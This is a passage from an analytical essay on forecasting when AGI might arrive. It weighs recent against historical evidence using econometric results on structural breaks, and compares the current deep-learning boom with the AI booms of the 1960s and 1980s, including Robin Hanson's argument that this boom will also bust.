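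A measure that does not depend on the same causes adds much more evidence than another benchmark of the same kind. With forty benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5 between them, one more of the same kind raises the effective sample size by about 0.001, while a fully independent one raises it by 1. Results such as the lack of acceleration on WeirdML therefore deserve more weight than a simple count of benchmarks would give them.

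Successive years are also correlated, because a method or a wave of investment that speeds up progress in one year usually affects the next. If neighboring years have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further year, five years provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent years, and fourteen provide about as much as 5.2. In the earlier example of the weight formula, this lowers the weight on five recent years from 69% to 50%.

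Correlation also weakens the case for the long count if the early failures share one cause, such as a lack of computing power.

### Too few regimes to measure how much they differ

The weight on recent years also depends on how much progress rates vary between regimes (τ), which a forecaster has to estimate from very few regimes.

If a forecaster knows the long-run average rate and has one new regime to compare with it, the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.45 to 32 times the observed gap, even with no noise in the data. The forecaster therefore has to rely on a prior for τ.

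In the earlier example, progress averaged 0.2 orders of magnitude a year over the long run and 0.6 over the last five years, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for single years. Suppose τ is either 0.05 or 0.2. The gap of 0.4 between the averages would be surprising if τ were 0.05, so it favors 0.2 by a factor of 7.4. If the five years carry only as much information as 2.2 independent years, chance could more easily explain the gap, and the factor falls to 1.8.

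| Initial chance that τ is 0.2 | Estimated current rate, five independent years | Estimated current rate, overlapping years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Someone who starts skeptical of large differences, and who allows for the overlap, should therefore give little weight to the recent pace, while someone who expected large differences should mostly accept it. If the hazard rises in proportion to progress, the first person can end up with a 6% chance of AGI in ten years and the second with 11%, as in the earlier example.

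The calculation assumes that nobody searched the data for a gap. If the forecaster chose the last five years because they looked fast, the gap is probably too large and gives too much support to a high τ.

A forecaster could get more evidence about τ from other technologies, for example by measuring how much the rate of progress changed when jet engines replaced propellers. That would provide many more regimes, but historians remember the replacements that made a large difference, so a sample of famous changes would overstate τ. The forecaster would also have to argue that AI resembles those technologies.

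### How much old data to keep

Econometricians often have to make a forecast soon after a series has changed. Pesaran and Timmermann, who found that some data from before the break can improve such a forecast, also worked out how much to keep. In the simplest case, the forecaster estimates an average from v₁ years before the break and v₂ years after it. The expected squared error is

Δ² (v₁/(v₁ + v₂))² + σ²/(v₁ + v₂)

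where Δ is the change in the average at the break. As the forecaster adds old years, the squared bias on the left grows and the variance on the right shrinks. The total is smallest when old years make up a share σ²/(2 v₂ Δ²) of the data, or when the forecaster uses the whole record if that share is out of reach.

With σ at 0.3, the best number of old years to include is:

| Change in the yearly rate | With 5 years since the break | With 14 years since the break |
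|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster can justify discarding old data almost immediately after a large break, but after a small one should keep decades of it at first and drop it as new data accumulate. Around 2010, the growth rate of training compute changed by about 0.46 orders of magnitude per year, which would be large enough to discard the earlier data if yearly growth is no noisier than in this example.

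Pesaran and Timmermann add that old data are less useful the noisier they are relative to the new data. That counts against AI's early record, which covers few systems and relies on rough estimates. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for more flexible models, including neural networks. One part of its upper bound on the error falls as the window gets longer, and another rises with the size of the break and the share of old data, so the full history is best if the break has no effect.

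In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate the date and size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods on a range of cases, simulating 5,000 series for each. Each series had 100 observations, with the break after the 75th. The figures below are squared forecast errors relative to using the whole record, so values below 1 are improvements.

| What changed at the break | Only data after the estimated break | Trade-off between bias and variance | Average over many windows |
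|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| A coefficient, by a small amount | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| A coefficient, by a large amount | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Only the noise, which increased | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.04 |

Discarding data from before a break works best when the break is large, since a large break is also easier to date. When the break is small, averaging forecasts from many windows of data works better because it doesn't depend on dating the break. When only the noise changes, using the whole record works best.

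After both changes in a coefficient, the trade-off method does slightly worse than discarding the old data. It needs estimates of the rates before and after the break, and errors in those estimates cancel its theoretical benefit. For the small change, knowing the true date of the break would have reduced the discard method's error from 0.86 to 0.75.

These simulations always had at least 25 observations after the break, whereas a yearly AI series has 14 since 2012 and six since 2020. The theory suggests that old data are more useful when there are so few new observations, but estimates of the break are also less accurate. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, cautions that standard large-sample approximations can be inaccurate soon after a break.

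Newer methods use the data to choose the window. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example in which the average of a series of 500 observations changes halfway through. The forecaster can use all 500 or only the last 250. The estimate from the full series lies midway between the old and new averages, so its squared distance from the recent average is a quarter of the squared change. If this exceeds a set threshold, the method drops the older half. Chance has little effect on the comparison with 250 observations on each side, but with six or fourteen yearly figures, chance could easily determine the result.

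*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window. It describes an alternative, which is to keep all the data but weight them. If there was a sudden break, observations within each regime get equal weight, but the weight differs between the two regimes. If the parameters change often by small amounts, older observations get steadily less weight. The second scheme suits AI if progress accelerated gradually, which the evidence doesn't rule out.

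The same idea works for a count of failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/20, restarting the count in 2012 gives a 23% chance of AGI in the next ten years, and counting every year since 1956 gives 10%. Counting each year before 2012 as a quarter of a failure gives 18%, and counting each as a tenth gives 21%. A forecaster who thinks the early attempts were unpromising but not hopeless can use a fraction like these.

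### An argument about seven years of language models

Forecasters who favor recent evidence usually make a simpler argument. In about five years, researchers went from building programs that could barely hold a conversation to building programs that write software. These forecasters therefore expect similar progress by default, and think anyone who expects it to stop has to explain why.

In a related dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard (2025) argued in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* that the chance of AGI within seven years was well below 0.1%. Bouchard expects AGI to require a new paradigm and thinks that even if one were discovered soon, it would be extremely unlikely to lead to AGI in that time.

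Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also doubts that language models will become AGI, but he used their history to challenge this confidence. In 2018, he wrote, almost nobody had heard of the approach or took it seriously. Seven years later, companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in it, and models could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. He suggested a starting estimate of near even odds that a new paradigm would go from obscure papers to AGI within seven years.

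Bouchard replied that the example doesn't help, whether or not language models lead to AGI. If they do, they have already taken seven years without getting there, and people with short timelines expect them to need another two to seven. If they don't, fast progress on them doesn't show that another paradigm could go from its start to AGI in seven years. Bouchard also objected that the apparent speed of progress depends on the endpoints. Deep learning took about four decades to reach AlexNet if the count starts in 1970, with the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

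Byrnes thought his comparison, if anything, understated the possible speed, because researchers now have far more computing power and better software than in 2018. Another commenter replied that developers have optimized much of this for current methods, so a new paradigm would probably run into new bottlenecks. Byrnes agreed that only some of it would carry over, but expected that part to save time.

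Both historical examples have the selection problem described above. Byrnes chose the most successful paradigm of the period, and Bouchard chose an unusually early starting point for deep learning. Neither example ends with AGI, so they don't measure how long AGI takes to arrive. But they suggest that the time from an idea to major results varies widely, which makes a probability below 0.1% hard to defend.

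Past failures can't justify that figure either. A 0.1% chance over seven years is about 0.014% a year, and it would take about 21,000 years of failure to bring the 95% upper bound down that far. Bouchard's confidence has to come from the post's other arguments, which are mostly about the limits of language models.

Byrnes suggests even odds of AGI within seven years after researchers find a new paradigm, which corresponds to a hazard of 9.4% a year. At that rate, fourteen years in a row without AGI would have a 25% chance, and seventy would have a chance of about one in a thousand. But if he is right that language models won't become AGI, researchers may not have found the new paradigm yet, and neither count tests his estimate.

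## Whether earlier AI booms would have passed for new regimes

The argument for restarting the count in 2012 can be tested on AI's two earlier booms, one after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and one around expert systems in the 1980s. Both times, well-informed people had reasons to believe that a new period had begun, and some of those reasons were similar to the ones people now give for deep learning.

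### The first boom, 1956 to the mid-1970s

At the end of 1966, a forecaster could point to ten years of surprising programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from a standard work on mathematical logic. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat him. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA held typed conversations by turning the user's own words into questions. Neural networks had also made headlines. In 1958 the US Navy expected one called the Perceptron to lead to machines that could walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A timeline of artificial intelligence (AI), 1940s to today* (2024).

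Early AI research also attracted money. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined.

Leading researchers predicted when AI would match human abilities. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than 25 years". He expected them to match the brain's problem-solving within ten years. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

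The setbacks began in 1966, when a government-sponsored committee called ALPAC published a damning report on machine translation and American funding for the field dried up. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that ambitious work on machine intelligence did not deserve support. Haigh notes that the council commissioned the report to justify ending its support for one laboratory, in Edinburgh. Meanwhile, Congress had barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military use.

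Most histories date the first AI winter from 1974 to 1980, but Haigh doubts that it happened. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. A few famous laboratories lost funding while the field as a whole grew quickly.

### The expert systems boom, about 1980 to the early 1990s

The second boom began with a diagnosis of what had gone wrong in the first. Early researchers had looked for powerful general methods of reasoning, but by the 1970s many had concluded that a program also needs a great deal of knowledge about its subject. Haigh's next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, quotes a 1983 textbook that called this one of the few firm results of AI's first 20 years. A forecaster in 1985 could therefore have made the relevance argument almost exactly as people make it today, by saying that the early attempts failed because they lacked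 an essential ingredient that researchers now had.

Expert systems stored specialists' knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules, which programmers wrote after interviewing the specialists. The best-known example, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's computer order required. Its first version had 480 rules. The manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

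Companies and governments responded on a large scale. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares this boom with the current one, puts investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. One founder recalled that a new expert-system company seemed to appear every week. Japan had begun its Fifth Generation project in 1982, with natural language interfaces among its goals. Fear of Japanese competition led to new programs in Britain, in Europe and at DARPA (formerly ARPA). Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge as rules. He estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading.

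Drew McDermott of Yale anticipated the bust in 1984. At the field's main American conference, he described a worst case in which, within five years, DARPA's program collapsed, the Japanese government gave up, every start-up failed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the term AI. Much of this came true. DARPA abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems shrank soon afterwards.

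The systems proved expensive to keep running. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its own, which few other companies could afford. Senator adds that expert systems were unreliable outside the cases their rules covered, couldn't learn, and often handled only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for instance, takes up little of a doctor's time. None of the four best-known companies in the business still exists. An analyst who worked with AI vendors at the time recalls in *AI memories* that the business never grew very large and got more attention than it deserved.

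### The restart rule in 1966 and 1985

A forecaster at the end of 1966 who counted from 1956 had seen ten years without AGI, so the Lindy rule gave even odds of AGI by 1976. A forecaster at the end of 1985 who restarted the count in 1980 had seen five, so the rule gave even odds by 1990. AGI did not arrive by either date. But even if the rule's odds were right, two misses in a row would happen a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence against it.

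The evidence is stronger if each count continues until the next restart. The first then has to explain why AGI did not arrive between 1966 and 1980, and the second why it did not arrive between 1985 and 2012. The table compares the Lindy rule with two versions of Davidson's formula:

| Rule | Chance of no AGI in 1967–1976 and 1986–1990 | Chance of no AGI in 1967–1980 and 1986–2012 |
|---|---|---|
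| Lindy rule, restarted in 1980 | 25% | 6.5% |
| First-trial probability 1/20, restarted in 1980 | 62% | 32% |
| First-trial probability 1/100, one count from 1956 | 88% | 73% |

Over the longer periods, the record is 11 times as likely under the cautious long count as under the Lindy rule, but only 2.3 times as likely as under a restart at 1/20. Most of the Lindy rule's disadvantage therefore comes from starting with no doubt about AGI. The longer test is also harsh, because a sensible forecaster would have stopped relying on the 1980 restart once expert systems had collapsed.

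The two booms are better evidence about how easily people mistake a boom for a new regime. The four rules for choosing a start date, which gave a range of answers for deep learning, would have given these:

| Start the count when... | 1956, judged in 1966 | 1980, judged in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| the main method changes | Yes: programs that search for solutions | Yes: rules taken from human experts |
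| the inputs change | Yes: computers and military money | Yes for money, not clearly for compute |
| researchers adopt AGI as their aim | Yes | Mostly no |
| one system handles many tasks | In name: the General Problem Solver | Partly: reusable "shells" |

The General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Simon and Shaw, could in principle be applied to any well-defined problem, but it worked only on small ones. A shell was an expert system without its rules. Stanford researchers made one from Mycin, their program for diagnosing blood infections, and users could add rules for another subject.

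Only the rule about aims clearly excludes 1980. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* describes how textbooks stopped discussing human-like intelligence once the early predictions became embarrassing, and the expert-system companies sold tools for narrow jobs. The forecast for 1990 is also a poor test, because few people in the 1980s were trying to build AGI.

It is also doubtful that 1980 began a new regime. Expert systems manipulated symbols using rules that people had written, as AI programs had done since the 1950s. Someone who doesn't restart the count for the reasoning models of 2024, because they build directly on language models, shouldn't restart it for expert systems either. That would leave only one earlier regime, which lasted about thirty years.

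Given this history, an impression of novelty seems to be weak evidence that a regime can produce AGI. Suppose a regime that can produce AGI would look like a new start 95% of the time. Both earlier booms looked like new starts but did not produce AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a 3/4 chance that the next boom incapable of producing it would look like one too. The impression then favors a capable regime by a factor of only 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3, which raises an initial belief of 15% to 18%. The 3/4 may be too high, because famous booms are a biased sample. Still, anyone who wants to restart the forecast in 2012 needs signs that the earlier booms lacked.

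### Robin Hanson's case that this boom is like the others

The economist Robin Hanson thinks such signs are missing. He left graduate school in 1984 to work in AI, stayed until 1993, and now says he believed the hype of the time. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he writes that booms of excitement and worry about automation have come every few decades for centuries, while machines have displaced workers at a slow and fairly steady rate. He adds that most earlier booms also had the cheaper hardware, better algorithms and additional data that commentators had used to explain the latest one.

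He also offers a model of the slow pace, in which the ability machines need to take over a job varies across many orders of magnitude and jobs are spread fairly evenly over that range. Steady exponential progress would then displace workers only gradually. The model makes a restart easier to test than Hanson's history does. If ability grows in step with training compute, machines should have crossed the range nearly four times as fast since 2010 and displaced workers faster too.

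In a 2016 post, *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, Hanson compared deep learning to an improvement that works only on the very largest pipes. Such an improvement makes for dramatic demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes lies in small ones. He argued that most companies would gain more from simple statistics on clean data than from advanced machine learning. He wrote that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it rested on hopes of remaking the world economy within two decades.

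In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson agreed that past experience is irrelevant if the regime has changed, but saw no evidence that it had. He said that in every boom people point mainly to impressive demonstrations. He considered AlphaGo a larger step than usual, but not out of line with seventy years of computing. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a 1971 program that discussed a table of toy blocks in fluent English, supports Hanson's suspicion of demonstrations. Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted its famous conversation and that the program had never worked reliably.

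Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and possibly several. He relied on experienced researchers' estimates of how far their own specialties had come in twenty years, which he trusts more than their guesses about AI in general. He also argued that innovation consists mostly of many small steps. If so, a constant annual hazard overstates the chance that human-level AI arrives early, because a field that has taken decades to get halfway is very unlikely to finish in the next five years.

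That argument depends on the halfway estimate, which is itself a judgment about how close AGI is. It also assumes that the second half will take about as long as the first, but faster growth in research inputs is a reason to doubt this.

Hanson's latest statement, *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, is mainly about the economy. GPT here stands for "general purpose technology", such as steam or electricity. Such technologies take decades to have a large effect because businesses have to reorganize around them. He counts four cycles since 1900 in which American share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose and fell roughly together, with the share booms ending around 1929, 1973, 2000 "and soon".

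The third date fits the history of AI badly. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms*. AI was therefore close to the bottom of its cycle when share prices were near their peak. Hanson's cycles may be informative about the stock market and public interest in automation, but they are a poor guide to when AI research prospers.

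### The 2016 forecast ten years later

No bust on the scale of the late 1980s has followed. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Hanson's forecast can't be scored strictly, because he gave no date for "soon" and made the forecast conditional on how far grand hopes were driving the boom, but ten years is longer than "soon" usually means.

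More usefully, he named signs that would show he was wrong:

- New methods would bring in huge revenue across a very wide range of uses. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion the same month. Together that is roughly a thousandth of world output. But McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed flat at 37%.
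- Share prices in the industry would rise far more than they had by 2016. They have. The Spectator Australia gives the price of large American companies in 2026 as 41 times their average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years, close to the record set before the crash of 2000.
- Automation would leave its historical range. By Hanson's reckoning, this would take the loss of most driving jobs and of ten other occupations as large within a few decades. Nothing like this has happened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report no widespread displacement, though employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs has fallen behind that of their peers.

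Share prices are hard to use as a sign of a new regime. In 2016 Hanson expected a real transformation to produce a large rise in share prices, but in his later account of cycles a share boom comes before a bust. A forecaster who counts high prices as evidence for both can't use them to tell which is coming.

Hanson expected advanced methods to suit only large problems because each company would need its own data and specialists. That premise has held up worse than his view of the economy, since a developer trains a language model once and millions of people then use it for small tasks. Hanson acknowledges that millions pay for such models, but he is asking about an effect large enough to appear in economic growth or employment.

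One critic named his tests in advance. In December 2019, the blog post *Another AI Winter?* offered to bet that AI researchers would spend more on compute in 2024 than in 2019. He gave a 10% chance to a clear overall decline in AI over roughly five years, 40% to clearly no decline and 50% to an ambiguous result. He was right about compute and, by most measures, there was no decline. But he also guessed, three years before ChatGPT, that hype aimed at the public had peaked.

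### How this boom differs

At an event reported in the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025), Jerry Kaplan, who co-founded a leading expert-system company, said of the current boom, "It's different just like last time," and he expects another bust.

Senator finds much in common between the expert systems and language model booms. Both centered on a single way of capturing knowledge, needed specialized hardware and took over the field's conferences. At AI's main American conference, the number of papers with language models in their titles rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. The first of these conferences, in 1980, had eight papers on expert systems, but it was far smaller, so the raw numbers exaggerate the difference.

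Language models learn from text, so they don't need the hand-written rules that made the expert systems of the 1980s so expensive. Corporate investment in AI was more than $252 billion in 2024, over 80 times the 1985 figure after adjusting for inflation, though the two estimates may not cover the same things. In the 1980s, small companies built specialized machines for AI, which cheaper general-purpose workstations soon overtook. Today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world and work alongside ordinary computing equipment.

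Senator proposes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. In realism, expectations slowly come down until people use the technology for what it does well. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He hopes for realism and thinks it far more likely than the other two, but doesn't rule out AGI from larger models. The paper leaves aside what language models can ultimately do, so its history is better evidence about funding than about AGI.

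People who think this time is different usually cite revenue, the range of tasks AI can do, the growth of compute and the length of the boom. Any two periods differ somehow, so a difference is stronger evidence if somebody could have named it as a test beforehand. Revenue meets that standard, since Hanson named it in 2016, and it clearly separates the present from the 1980s. But revenue, like the rise in spending after 2010, is better evidence of commercial value than of progress toward AGI.

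The range of tasks bears more directly on AGI. Hanson complained in 2019 that people in the 1960s had thought a machine able to play chess could do anything, because they didn't appreciate how many kinds of task there are. A fair test based on that complaint is whether one system can do many tasks that its developers did not program individually. GPT-3 and its successors pass this test, but the General Problem Solver and the expert-system shells fail it because somebody had to write a new description or new rules for each new use. Haigh, who is scathing about the hype, agrees that neural networks have exceeded expectations in one application after another since the 2010s, while earlier AI rarely worked outside the laboratory. But a forecaster in 1966 could have chosen too easy a test, and today's may also be too easy, for example if AGI depends on learning on the job.

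A compute test for a new regime was in print long before the deep learning era. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that AI was held back by inadequate hardware. He expected supercomputers to match the human brain before 2010 and personal computers to do so by 2030. The machines of 1966 and 1985 fell far short of any such threshold, so the present boom passes this test and the two earlier ones fail it. The rapid growth of training compute since 2010 is weaker evidence of a new regime, because nobody seems to have specified a growth rate in advance and most of the growth comes from higher spending, which is itself part of the boom.

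The length of the deep learning boom doesn't help show that it is a new regime, because an earlier boom lasted longer. Deep learning has gone fourteen years without a winter, from 2012 to 2026, twice as long as expert systems did between 1980 and 1987. But the first AI boom lasted eighteen years on the usual dates, from 1956 to 1974. If Haigh is right that there was no winter in the 1970s, AI research grew for about thirty years without reaching AGI.

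### A funding bust or a technical stall

If Hanson's bust comes, it will not by itself show that the case for a restart was wrong. Investment can fall while a method is still improving, or continue after it has stopped improving. EconoFact cites railroads and the internet as technologies that succeeded after an investment bust. It contrasts these with canals, which railroads made redundant, and suggests that language models could also be made redundant.

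Research continued through the AI winter that followed the expert systems boom. In 1986, as conference attendance peaked, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train neural networks with several layers. Judea Pearl published his work on reasoning with probabilities in 1988. Haigh writes that statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in language analysis by about 1992. In 1996 a manufacturer began selling check-reading machines that used a neural network from Bell Labs. Much of this work went by names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, so a forecaster who followed only the field called "AI" would have missed it.

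Someone who judged AI methods by their funding in 1985 would have wrongly chosen Cyc's approach over neural networks. Cyc survived the AI winter, moved to a private company in 1994 and has grown to 30 million rules, but Lenat's plan for it to teach itself the rest by reading never worked out. Neural networks were out of favor for most of the 1970s and 1980s, and the 1983 textbook that stressed knowledge dismissed them in two sentences.

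A bust would still delay AGI if deep learning is the way to reach it. If spending stayed constant, cheaper hardware would increase training compute about 1.5-fold a year, compared with about fourfold recently, so a tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of less than two. In Davidson's model with an upper limit on the compute AGI could require, this slowdown lowers the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 from roughly a third to roughly a tenth, even though deep learning has become no less promising.

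A technical stall would weaken the case for the restart more than a loss of funding would. Developers would keep buying more compute, but their systems would hardly improve, as happened with Go programs between 2000 and 2006. That would lower the probability that deep learning can reach AGI at all. The two problems can occur together, as they did with expert systems, and they are hard to tell apart in practice. Disappointing results drive investors away, and without funding nobody runs the large experiments that would show whether the method could still improve.

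A forecaster who counts growth in compute instead of years should also give less weight to each year of a future AI winter. A year in which compute grew 1.5-fold would count for a little over a quarter as much as a year in which it grew fourfold.
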